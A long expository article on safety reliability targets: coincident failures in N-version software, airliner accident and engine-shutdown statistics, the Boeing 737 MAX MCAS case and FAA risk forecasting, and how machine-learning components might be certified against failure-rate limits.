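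The experiment had limits. Students wrote the programs, which were only 327 to 1,004 lines long and all solved the same problem. However, the student with the most experience of real-time programming also made several of the shared mistakes. Some advocates of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper concluded that engineers cannot assume that versions fail independently, not that the technique never works, and recommended waiting for more evidence before using it where lives are at stake.

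### Why separate authors make programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically that programs written independently do not necessarily fail independently. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on x, so that harder inputs have a higher θ. The average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, is the failure probability p of a randomly chosen program.

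For a given input, the chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is θ(x) squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than p², even if the programmers never communicate. The table below shows the size of this effect when the average program fails on one input in 10,000 and all its failures are on hard inputs.

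| Share of inputs that are hard | Programs that fail on a hard input | Two programs both fail | Three programs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 10^-8 | 10^-12 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10^-6 | 10^-8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10^-5 | 10^-6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | All | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |

A single program has the same reliability in every row, so testing programs one at a time would not distinguish between these cases. The third row gives the same result for three programs as a β of 1 percent did at the start of this section.

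Voting can also make failure more likely. If 60 percent of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a single program has a 60 percent chance of failing on it, but a majority vote of three programs has a 65 percent chance. As the number of programs increases, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on that input.

### What diversity still buys

A set of diverse programs can still be much more reliable than a single program. The figures below are averages over all possible choices from the 27 programs, calculated from Knight and Leveson's counts.

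| System | Failures per million tests, from the experiment | Failures per million tests, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three programs, at least two fail | 37 | 1 |

Majority voting among three programs therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 19, whereas independent failures would have given a factor of more than 600. When one program failed, a second chosen at random failed with it about 2 percent of the time. This β is lower than any that Hauge and colleagues found for the equipment they studied, though it is an average over very different pairs.

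The benefit is greatest when the system has a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that turned red if two programs disagreed. Two programs also controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. If they kept disagreeing, the system disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures. In both systems, one wrong program could cause an interruption, but a dangerous output required both to be wrong in nearly the same way. Eckhardt and Lee consider systems with no safe state, in which disagreement without a correct majority is a failure.

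Developers can also make the programs differ deliberately, for example by requiring different algorithms or programming languages. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extend Eckhardt and Lee's model to two development methods, A and B, each with its own set of hard inputs. The formula becomes

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

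The covariance measures whether inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. The programs fail together more often than independent ones would if it is positive, and less often if it is negative, which happens when one method tends to succeed where the other fails. Suppose each method has a 1 percent chance of failing on 1 percent of inputs and never fails on the rest. If the hard inputs are the same for both methods, both programs fail with a probability of 10^-6. If the two sets of hard inputs do not overlap, the programs never fail together.

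This is a good reason to use different methods, but it doesn't provide a number for a fault tree. Nobody can list the hard inputs in advance, and joint failures of ultra-reliable programs are too rare to measure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it as an axiom. An engineer can reasonably expect a diverse pair to be more reliable than a single program without being able to show that it is a thousand times more reliable.

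Diversity can also introduce errors. Hauge and colleagues point out that technicians who maintain several kinds of device work on each kind less often and so become less familiar with it. They think it is worthwhile to measure liquid level in different ways, because one method may become inaccurate when the liquid's density changes, but they see less benefit in using different kinds of valves or pressure sensors.

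Cost used to be the main practical obstacle to writing several versions of a program, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same specification because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to these programs too, with θ as the proportion of generated programs that fail on a given input. If most of the programs a model writes fail on the same inputs, generating more of them will not help.

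## What do fleet records show about whether aircraft meet the targets?

Large jets have fatal accidents from system failures at a rate below 10^-7 per flight hour, the limit British regulators set for all catastrophic failure conditions combined. Fleet records can almost never confirm that a single condition meets its limit of 10^-9 per flight hour, because even the largest fleets do not fly enough hours. The records can show that a condition occurs far more often than the limit allows, as they did for the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes.

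### Which limits a fleet can check

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 78.3 million flight hours by large commercial jets in 2025, and 1,969 million since 1959. The table below gives the expected number of events if a failure condition occurs at exactly the stated rate. The second column assumes 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

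| Rate per flight hour | One type, one year | All large jets, 2025 | All large jets, 1959 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 30 | 783 | 19,690 |
| 10^-7 | 0.3 | 8 | 197 |
| 10^-9 | 0.003 | 0.08 | 2 |

One year of this fleet's records is enough to check a rate of 10^-5 per hour. Checking a rate of 10^-7 takes ten years without an event, by the 3/r rule for failure-free testing. Checking 10^-9 takes three billion hours, about 1.5 times the total flown by all large jets since 1959. That total also combines dozens of different designs, and a good record for one type's hydraulics is weak evidence about another's.

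Casting doubt on a claim of 10^-9 per flight hour takes much less experience than confirming it. A condition at that rate has only a one in a thousand chance of occurring in a type's first million flight hours, so if it does occur, the calculation was probably wrong. But a type with a hundred such conditions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one occurring in that time, so investigators still have to find out what failed and whether the analysis had allowed for it.

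### Accidents caused by aircraft systems

Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of government officials and industry leaders, assigned each to one principal category. Boeing's regional tables list five under system or component failure, two of which involved engines. The independent Flight Safety Foundation reports that the same fleet had flown 1.26 billion hours by the end of 2014. Subtracting those hours and an estimate for 2015 from the fleet's total through 2025 leaves about 650 million hours for 2016 to 2025.

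Five accidents in 650 million hours is a rate of 7.7 × 10^-9 per hour, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.5 × 10^-9 to 1.8 × 10^-8. If systems had caused accidents at the full British allowance of 10^-7 per hour, there would have been about 65.

Whether aircraft meet the targets depends on which accidents count as system failures. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after the same software responded to false sensor data, but the regional tables list the Ethiopian Airlines crash under system failure and the Lion Air crash under loss of control in flight. The table below uses progressively wider definitions of system failure.

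| Accidents attributed to systems | Number, 2016 to 2025 | Rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Principal category is system or component failure | 5 | 7.7 × 10^-9 |
| The same, plus the Lion Air crash | 6 | 9.2 × 10^-9 |
| The same, plus every other loss of control in flight | 11 | 1.7 × 10^-8 |
| Every fatal accident | 31 | 4.8 × 10^-8 |

Even the rate in the last row is below 10^-7 per hour. Non-fatal accidents could matter too, since a catastrophic failure condition normally destroys the aircraft but may kill nobody. Over the same period, Boeing counts 57 accidents that wrote off an aircraft without killing anyone. If systems had caused all 57, which is very unlikely, adding the original five would give 62 accidents, or 9.5 × 10^-8 per hour. The fleet as a whole therefore meets the old allowance under any reasonable attribution of accidents to systems.

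Systems account for 16 percent of the fatal accidents, close to the 10 percent that British regulators assumed in the original derivation. The overall accident rate has changed much more. The regulators started from one severe accident per million hours, and the fatal accident rate is now about a twentieth of that. If they repeated their four steps with today's figures, they would limit each failure condition to about 8 × 10^-11 per hour.

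Different organizations count different accidents. For 2025, Boeing lists three fatal accidents, while IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts eight. Half of those eight involved turboprops, which Boeing leaves out. The International Civil Aviation Organization counts four, according to Human Progress' *Global Airline Safety Improved as Accident Rates Fell in 2025*. Boeing also leaves out accidents whose cause is undetermined, such as the June 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people. If investigators attribute that crash to a system, the count in the first row will rise from five to six.

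The fleet average can also be good even when one aircraft type is unsafe. Most of the 650 million hours come from mature designs, so a new aircraft with a dangerous flaw adds too few hours to change the average much.

### Engine shutdowns on long overwater flights

Regulators continuously check one reliability target against fleet records. Twin-engine airliners may fly far from any airport only if their engines rarely shut down in flight. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) sets limits on the rate of these shutdowns, averaged over the previous 12 months across the world fleet of each combination of aircraft and engine.

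| Permitted flying time to an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Rate per engine-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 5 × 10^-5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 10^-5 |

An aircraft type normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA will judge its record. At the strictest limit on the shutdown rate, 2.5 shutdowns would be expected in that time. A thousand twin-engine aircraft accumulate about six million engine-hours a year, so at the same limit they would have about 60 shutdowns a year, enough to detect a real change from one year to the next.

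The event that matters most is the loss of both engines, which is too rare to measure this way, so engineers calculate it from the shutdown rate. In a simplified version of the calculation, each engine stops at a rate r per hour, and the aircraft then needs D hours to reach an airport on the other. The rate at which it loses both is

2r × rD = 2r²D.

With r at 2 × 10^-5 and a three-hour diversion, this gives 2.4 × 10^-9 per flight hour. Halving r gives 6 × 10^-10. Using its own risk model, the FAA concluded that, at the strictest limit, independent engine failures are so unlikely to cause a total loss of thrust that safety work should focus on other dangers. The calculation leaves out shared causes, such as the missing oil seals that nearly brought down an Eastern Air Lines jet in 1983. If one shutdown in a thousand had a cause that stopped both engines, that would add about 10^-8 per hour,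 far more than independent failures contribute.

The measured shutdown rate is hard to interpret for small fleets. In the FAA's example, an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, can have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten such aircraft exceeds that limit after one shutdown and stays above it for a year. Even if its engines' true shutdown rate were exactly at the limit, the airline would have a 52 percent chance of at least one shutdown in any year. The FAA therefore uses slightly higher rates to prompt a review of an individual airline. It does not withdraw permission solely because the rate is high, but looks for a common cause or a systemic problem in the airline's program.

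If the world fleet's shutdown rate exceeds its limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they will reduce it. The FAA can also order specific repairs or withdraw approval for long overwater flights. Copies of the regulations on CustomsMobile show that the shutdown limits were still in force in September 2026.

Even counting engine shutdowns requires a careful definition. Airlines disputed whether to count an engine that stops and restarts. The FAA counts it if a pilot briefly switches the engine off and on, but not if the engine's control system relights it automatically. The FAA also excludes an engine that keeps running but doesn't deliver the thrust the pilot wants, even though such an engine may be of little use.

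The limits on engine shutdowns seem to have made engines more reliable. Before 1985, the FAA considered 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours the best that the industry could achieve. By 2007, rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower, which the FAA attributes to better designs and to maintenance programs that corrected problems found in service. Some of this improvement might have happened without the limits, but a limit that manufacturers could fail to meet gave them a reason to keep fixing problems.

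### Accepted probabilities and later measurements

Safety calculations also use probabilities for events outside the aircraft's systems, such as strong winds or flying so slowly that the wings are close to losing lift. The FAA's 2024 guidance lists older accepted values for several of these events alongside results from Netherlands Aerospace Centre studies.

| Event | Older value, per flight | Later study, per flight | Older value divided by later one |
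|---|---|---|---|
| Headwind above 25 knots at takeoff or landing | 10^-2 | 5 × 10^-3 | 2 |
| Crosswind above 20 knots at takeoff or landing | 10^-2 | 3 × 10^-3 | 3 |
| Flight above the maximum operating speed | 10^-2 | 2 × 10^-3 | 5 |
| Condition that requires a stall warning | 10^-2 | 4 × 10^-6 | 2,500 |
| Stall | 10^-5 | 5 × 10^-8 | 200 |

The older values are close for winds and excessive speed, which crews encounter often, but much too high for stalls and stall warnings. With 33.1 million departures in 2025, the older stall probability would mean about 330 stalls a year among all large jets. A probability of 5 × 10^-8 means fewer than two, so no single airline could estimate it from its own flights.

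The FAA labels both older stall figures "in-service observation". But if one flight in a hundred needed a stall warning, the world's large jets would need about 900 a day. The guidance does not explain the gap, though the observers may have used a broader definition or studied older aircraft.

All the older values are conservative, because they make a combined failure look more likely than it is. However, the older stall figures imply that a warning condition turns into a stall once in a thousand cases, while the later ones imply once in 80. An engineer who updated only the warning-condition figure and kept the old ratio would get a stall probability of 4 × 10^-9 per flight, about a twelfth of the measured one.

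Rare events can be estimated consistently if airlines have to report them. In 2007, the FAA put the rate of cargo and baggage compartment fires at about 10^-7 per flight hour. Its 2024 guidance gives 3.5 × 10^-8 for cargo compartments, which is lower by only about a factor of three.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 on board. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

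Boeing had fitted the aircraft with larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, engineers added a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air with one sensor at a time. On both flights, the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

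One sensor could have this much influence because of the severity rating. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The limit for a major failure condition is 10^-5 per flight hour, and a single failure is allowed to cause it. A "catastrophic" rating would have required a limit of 10^-9 per flight hour and a design in which no single sensor failure could cause the activation.

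The rating depended on Boeing's expectation that pilots would recognize the movement as a familiar fault and switch off the motor causing it. After the first crash, a Boeing official told the pilots' union at American Airlines that MCAS did not depend on a single part, because a trained pilot was part of the system, but Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

Boeing also had evidence against its assumption. FAA guidance allows four seconds for a pilot to recognize and react to such a fault. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

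In a December 2018 presentation, Boeing told the FAA that it had not tested in a simulator the loss of one sensor followed by false data from the other, because it had put that combination in the "extremely improbable" category. Boeing had identified false data from a single sensor as a hazard but had not analyzed it in combination with the other failures. It had also treated repeated activations as no worse than a single activation. Boeing concluded that none of this broke FAA rules, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in an internal review in early 2019.

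### The observed crash rate

Boeing had delivered 387 aircraft by the time of the second crash, including nearly 150 after the first. If deliveries rose steadily and each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet had flown roughly 900,000 hours. Two crashes in that time give a rate of about 2 × 10^-6 per hour, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 × 10^-7 to 8 × 10^-6. The estimated rate is about 2,000 times the limit of 10^-9 per hour for a catastrophic failure condition. If the true rate were 10^-9, the chance of two or more crashes in that time would have been less than one in two million.

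Yet the whole interval is below 10^-5, the limit for the "major" rating that Boeing had chosen. The false activations may well have been rare enough for that rating. Boeing's mistake was to rate their severity too low, which better failure-rate data would not have corrected.

The lifetime figures now make the 737 MAX look much safer than it was before its grounding. Boeing's table gives it 0.27 hull losses per million departures by the end of 2025, or two crashes in about 7.4 million flights. Before the grounding, the rate was roughly five per million. Almost all the flights in Boeing's figure took place after engineers redesigned MCAS, so the figure is an average of two different designs.

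### How the FAA forecast more crashes

Certification limits apply to an aircraft before it enters service. When a problem appears later, the FAA has to decide whether the existing fleet can keep flying and how soon airlines must make repairs. For large aircraft it uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes its main measure as the number of fatal events to expect if nobody corrects the problem. For a part that fails at a constant rate, the calculation is essentially

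expected fatal accidents = failure rate × remaining fleet hours × chance that a failure is fatal.

The FAA applied TARAM to the 737 MAX on December 3, 2018, five weeks after the first crash. It assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years and that one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. It estimated that there would be more than 15 further crashes and over 2,900 deaths unless Boeing changed MCAS. The estimate already accounted for an emergency directive the FAA had issued in November to remind pilots of the procedure.

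If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, 15 crashes would mean a rate of 3.5 × 10^-8 per hour, 35 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to finish new software by July 2019. A fleet of about 400 aircraft would fly some 700,000 hours in those seven months. At the forecast rate, the chance of a crash in that time was about 2 percent.

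This small number depended on the assumption that one crew in a hundred would fail. Under that assumption, a crash rate of 3.5 × 10^-8 per hour implies 3.5 × 10^-6 false activations per hour, or two or three during the seven months. The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew had landed safely, so by December one of the two known activations had ended in a crash. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes before July would be about 1.2, not 0.02. Two activations on the same aircraft are weak evidence for any particular failure rate, but they are hard to reconcile with one in a hundred. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also cites the test pilot's failure as a reason to doubt the assumption.

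The FAA said it had used the forecast to validate its decision to warn pilots, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Administrator Steve Dickson told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause at the time. In later written answers, Dickson acknowledged the FAA had known about the faulty sensor and how MCAS had responded, and had already decided that Boeing would have to change the design. A second assessment, after the Ethiopian crash, led the FAA to ground the aircraft.

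The TARAM analysis therefore showed the problem, and its long-term forecast was alarming even with an optimistic assumption. The FAA erred by relying on the short-term risk without checking how much that figure would change if pilots did worse than assumed. The FAA has since drafted a revised *TARAM Handbook* and a policy to replace the one it issued in 2011.

### Do aircraft become safe by calculation or by experience?

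The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that calculation cannot explain the safety of airliners. Tests and models cannot establish a failure rate near 10^-9, because engineers can never be sure that their tests resemble real service closely enough or that their models leave nothing out. Airliners are nevertheless extraordinarily reliable, which Downer attributes to long experience with designs that change slowly. Airlines fly many similar aircraft for decades, investigators study the failures, and manufacturers apply the lessons to the next model. If a design changed radically, much of that experience would no longer apply. Downer concludes that other industries cannot have the same confidence in calculated reliability as aviation unless they have a comparable history.

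The accident record gives this argument considerable support. The Flight Safety Foundation, using Boeing's data, reports that the fatal accident rate for jets fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to less than five in 1969. The FAA did not adopt numerical limits until 1982, so the 10^-9 limit cannot explain that improvement. Boeing's table shows a similar pattern across versions of the 737, with fatal hull losses per million departures falling from 0.87 for the first generation to 0.27 for the second and 0.08 for the third. The rate then rose to 0.27 for the MAX, whose crashes came from a new function rather than from inherited parts. Pilot training, air traffic control and navigation also improved over these decades, so aircraft design can explain only part of the improvement.

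Calculating failure probabilities helps engineers decide where to put redundancy, even if the resulting number is unreliable. A fault tree can show that a second hydraulic pump gives no protection against a power failure if both pumps share one supply, or that mechanics need to check a hidden valve more often. These conclusions often hold even if the failure rates are wrong by a factor of three. Waiting for accidents to reveal the same weaknesses would lead to deaths, and it would be slow, because system failures now cause only about one fatal accident every two years.

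New technology has not made airliners less safe either. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes the long decline in accident rates to the new technology in each generation of aircraft and to continuous smaller improvements. As a manufacturer, Airbus has an interest in that explanation, and newer aircraft also benefit from better airports and training. Still, Downer's argument would be too strong if it implied that only unchanged designs can be trusted.

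The 737 MAX fits both views. Experience exposed a flaw that the analysis had missed, as Downer would expect. But the rules already contained the standard remedy for a catastrophic single failure, and a correct severity rating would have required it before anyone flew. Calculation and redundancy failed here because Boeing's engineers misjudged what pilots would do, and experience is a better guide to that than a fault tree.

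Downer's argument therefore explains how people know that an airliner is safe better than it explains how engineers make it safe. The rules for long overwater flights rely on both engineering and service records. The FAA originally required a service record before it would approve an aircraft for these flights, but for the Boeing 777 it introduced a way to qualify without one. Manufacturers who use this route must design the engines to meet the same shutdown limits and show how they have applied lessons from earlier aircraft. Once the world fleet has flown 250,000 engine-hours, they must also keep the measured shutdown rate within those limits.

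## Can a machine-learning component be certified against these bands?

Engineers can test whether a machine-learning component meets a target in the less strict bands, but not in the strictest ones. The new functional-safety standards also provide no way to approve a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. A designer who needs a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour therefore has to get most of the risk reduction from another component, such as a conventional monitor that can overrule the network.

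A machine-learning component gets its behavior from training on examples, not from rules a programmer wrote. Most published safety work on such components concerns neural networks that recognize objects in camera images.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

Developers usually report how often a model is right on a set of test images, while safety standards limit dangerous failures per hour or per demand. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) compares the two. The best classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, are wrong on about 1 percent of images even when allowed five guesses per image, whereas a SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10^8 hours. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom, makes the same comparison for railways. The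 accuracy target for models there is typically 80 to 99 percent, and the industry uses AI only where safety does not depend on it.

The gap is real, but the error rate is measured per image and the limit per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 1 percent means 360 wrong answers an hour. If each caused a catastrophe, a limit of 10^-9 per hour would allow about three errors in 100 trillion images. But a single wrong answer rarely has any effect, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later and a person or another system may notice what the network missed. Engineers have to work out which patterns of errors would produce the failure condition before they can convert one rate into the other.

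### How a detector that misses one image in ten can meet an aircraft target

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, carries out this conversion for an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera on the aircraft feeds a neural network that looks for "No Entry" signs at airports, and the system warns the pilots if they are taxiing toward one. (The system can also brake automatically, but Pai analyzes only the warning.)

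1. **Severity.** The pilots are already watching for signs, so a missing warning is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10^-3 per flight hour.
2. **Allocation.** A fault tree gives the network's missed signs a share of 4 × 10^-4 per flight. An average flight passes two signs, which leaves 2 × 10^-4 for each.
3. **Time.** The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 meters per second, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 meters per second every second. Stopping therefore takes about 66 meters. The system has to detect signs from 85 meters away, so it has about 1.2 seconds, in which the network examines 12 images.
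4. **Vote.** The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images. It misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.
5. **Error per image.** If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign altogether is

P(missed) = Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to 12,

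where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p at 0.1, this gives 5 × 10^-5, a quarter of the allowance. The probability reaches the allowance when p is about 0.124, so Pai requires a miss rate of no more than 0.1 in tests.

6. **Test size.** Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. For the measured miss rate to be within 0.012 of the true one, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of a larger error, the test needs 26,393 independent images.

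A network that is wrong on one image in ten can therefore meet a target of two missed signs in 10,000. The result also depends on the formula. An earlier study of the same system used a different one, allowing a miss rate of 0.19 and requiring only five detections. By Pai's formula, that combination would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the target.

The weak point is the assumption that the images fail independently. The 12 images show the same sign in the same light within about a second, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the rest. If one in 100 single-image misses had a cause that spoiled all 12 images, the system would miss about one sign in 1,000, five times the allowed rate. To stay within that rate, such causes could account for no more than about one in 670 single-image misses.

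The formula also gives implausible answers at stricter targets. It implies that the same vote would miss fewer than one sign in a billion if the network missed 2 percent of images. That would be true only if causes that spoil all 12 images accounted for fewer than one in 20 million missed images, and no one could show that by inspecting single images.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that the formula is only for setting the requirement and that engineers must verify the finished component on realistic sequences of images. The evidence has to come from that test, because a network could meet the requirement for single images and still miss far too many signs. The test is practical for this target: by the 3/r rule for failure-free testing, 15,000 approaches to a sign without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 2 × 10^-4 at 95 percent confidence, and an airline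 could record that many in 7,500 flights. A target of 10^-9 per sign would take three billion approaches.

Pai's fault tree departs from aviation practice by including a failure probability for the network. Pai justifies this with the same argument used for ordinary software, that the inputs that cause errors arrive unpredictably. Pai expects regulators to require both a development assurance level and a numerical target for learned components. The analysis leaves out false alarms and cases where the network mistakes one sign for another, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

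### Are there ever enough test images?

In a paper subtitled "Why You Will Never Have Enough Images", Goldman and Tsotsos estimate that a camera with a resolution of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels could capture at least 10^400 different images, a figure they call very conservative. No test set could include more than a negligible share of them, and Goldman and Tsotsos ask whether even a billion images would be enough.

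The number of possible images matters less than this suggests, because the precision of an error rate estimated from a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. By the 3/r rule, zero errors on 3,000 randomly chosen images support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, whether there are 10^20 possible images or 10^400. Goldman and Tsotsos themselves accept that random samples support reliable estimates.

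Goldman and Tsotsos argue more convincingly that test sets are not random samples. The people who build them choose categories, such as red cars on sunny days, and fill each with whatever images are convenient, often from a search engine. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, and it is reliable only if the selection within each category is close to random. They cite a classic study in which a hand-picked sample of Italian towns gave poor estimates for every characteristic that the selectors had not deliberately balanced. Similarly, when researchers built new test sets for ImageNet by following the original procedure, existing image classifiers did much worse on them.

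How much this matters depends on the target. Suppose snow covers the sign on one approach in a thousand, and the network always misses it. That adds 10^-3 to the probability of missing a sign, five times Pai's allowance, but a test set without snow would not reveal the problem. An engineer can probably think of every condition that affects one approach in a thousand. But a limit of 10^-9 would be exceeded by a condition that occurs once in 100 million approaches if the network always failed in it, and nobody can list every condition that rare.

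Goldman and Tsotsos call dataset bias "an unsolvable problem", but they describe an exception. A hospital could test a model on every X-ray it takes in a year, which would be close to a random sample of that hospital's future X-rays, provided they did not change much. An airline could likewise record every sign its aircraft approach. The result would apply only to those airports and that camera, and the airline would have to repeat the test if either changed.

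They recommend that evaluators examine how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on accuracy. But according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the usual tools for explaining a trained network may misrepresent its reasoning, especially when its inputs are correlated. They trust an explanation only if the model is simple enough to understand directly, like a decision tree, and such models are a poor substitute for a network that has to recognize objects.

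### Which kinds of AI the standards cover

Until recently, functional-safety standards either did not address AI or prohibited it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) divides AI technology into three classes according to whether engineers know how to show that it is safe. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes to define its scope.

| Class | Definition in TR 5469 | Treatment in the draft of IEC 61508 |
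|---|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review it under existing functional-safety standards | The standard applies |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction | The standard applies together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | No known methods achieve the necessary properties | The scope mentions only the hardware that runs it |

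For class III, the draft says only that a SIL can apply to the hardware. A manufacturer could therefore claim that a processor is suitable for SIL 3 functions even though the network running on it has no accepted safety rating. Buyers could easily misread such a label, as with the "SIL 3 pump".

The class depends on the state of engineering knowledge as well as on the algorithm. A model can belong to class I if engineers choose its parameters by hand or can analyze and verify the ones it has learned. ISO/IEC expects deep-learning models to be in class II or III, although the software libraries that run them can be in class I. An unchanged network would move from class III to class II if someone found adequate methods for verifying it.

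The report also grades how a system uses AI. At level A1, the AI can make decisions within a safety function. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, designers have isolated the AI so that it cannot affect safety. The report's example scheme allows a model to keep learning in service only at level D, because the model would gradually become different from the one engineers tested.

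TS 22440 is meant to supply the additional requirements for class II. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as the work of a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains the application examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

EASA is developing separate rules for AI in aviation. It has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

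The industry's counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning is a joint standard from SAE International, which calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, the European organization for aviation equipment standards, which calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. EUROCAE and SAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a target publication date of June 2026. Supporting information and an analysis of gaps concerning reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. Pai says the existing guidance, including a 2024 concept paper from EASA, does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety target.

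### A certificate with a number on it

Levy and Perl propose to certify neural networks in two stages. First, a regulator publicly sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then uses a statistical test to show that the network stays within that limit. An independent body could repeat the test because it doesn't require access to the network's internals. The developer would have to repeat it after every significant update.

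The test starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example by adding glare. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, sometimes after a mathematical transformation, the fitted curve gives the probability that confidence in a wrong answer will exceed a chosen level. The test then averages the results over many starting images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin of error.

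Separating the two decisions is useful because engineers cannot calculate how much risk the public should accept, and a published limit would let anyone check the developer's claim. But Levy and Perl's example is a car's emergency brake with a limit of 10^-9 per hour, and their test cannot show that the brake meets that limit.

One problem is the number of images required. Levy and Perl say developers can calculate it in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, but they do not give the result. For a margin of 10^-9 at 99 percent confidence, it is about 2.3 × 10^18 starting images. At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The ordinary failure-free rule would need only 4.6 billion independent trials. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and warn that developers might have to abandon models that are safe enough.

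The normal distribution is also a weak basis for estimating such small probabilities. A value with a one-in-a-billion chance of being exceeded lies six standard deviations above the mean, far beyond anything in a sample of a few thousand, so a good fit to the sample is little evidence of a good fit there. Levy and Perl report that the method's estimates were within 1 percent of the exact answer for small collision-avoidance networks. In a test on text with random typing errors, it estimated a robustness of 94.44 percent against a true figure of 94.61 percent. These are good results for measuring moderate probabilities, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than 10^-9.

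If the scores are not normally distributed, as often happens when language models receive text with typing errors, Levy and Perl suggest choosing a different range of alterations, such as replacing words with similar ones. The test may then work, but the certificate no longer covers typing errors. Even with a suitable range, the certificate doesn't cover mistakes on unaltered images, because the test starts only from images the network gets right. A network that overlooked one pedestrian in ten could still get a good score for the other nine.

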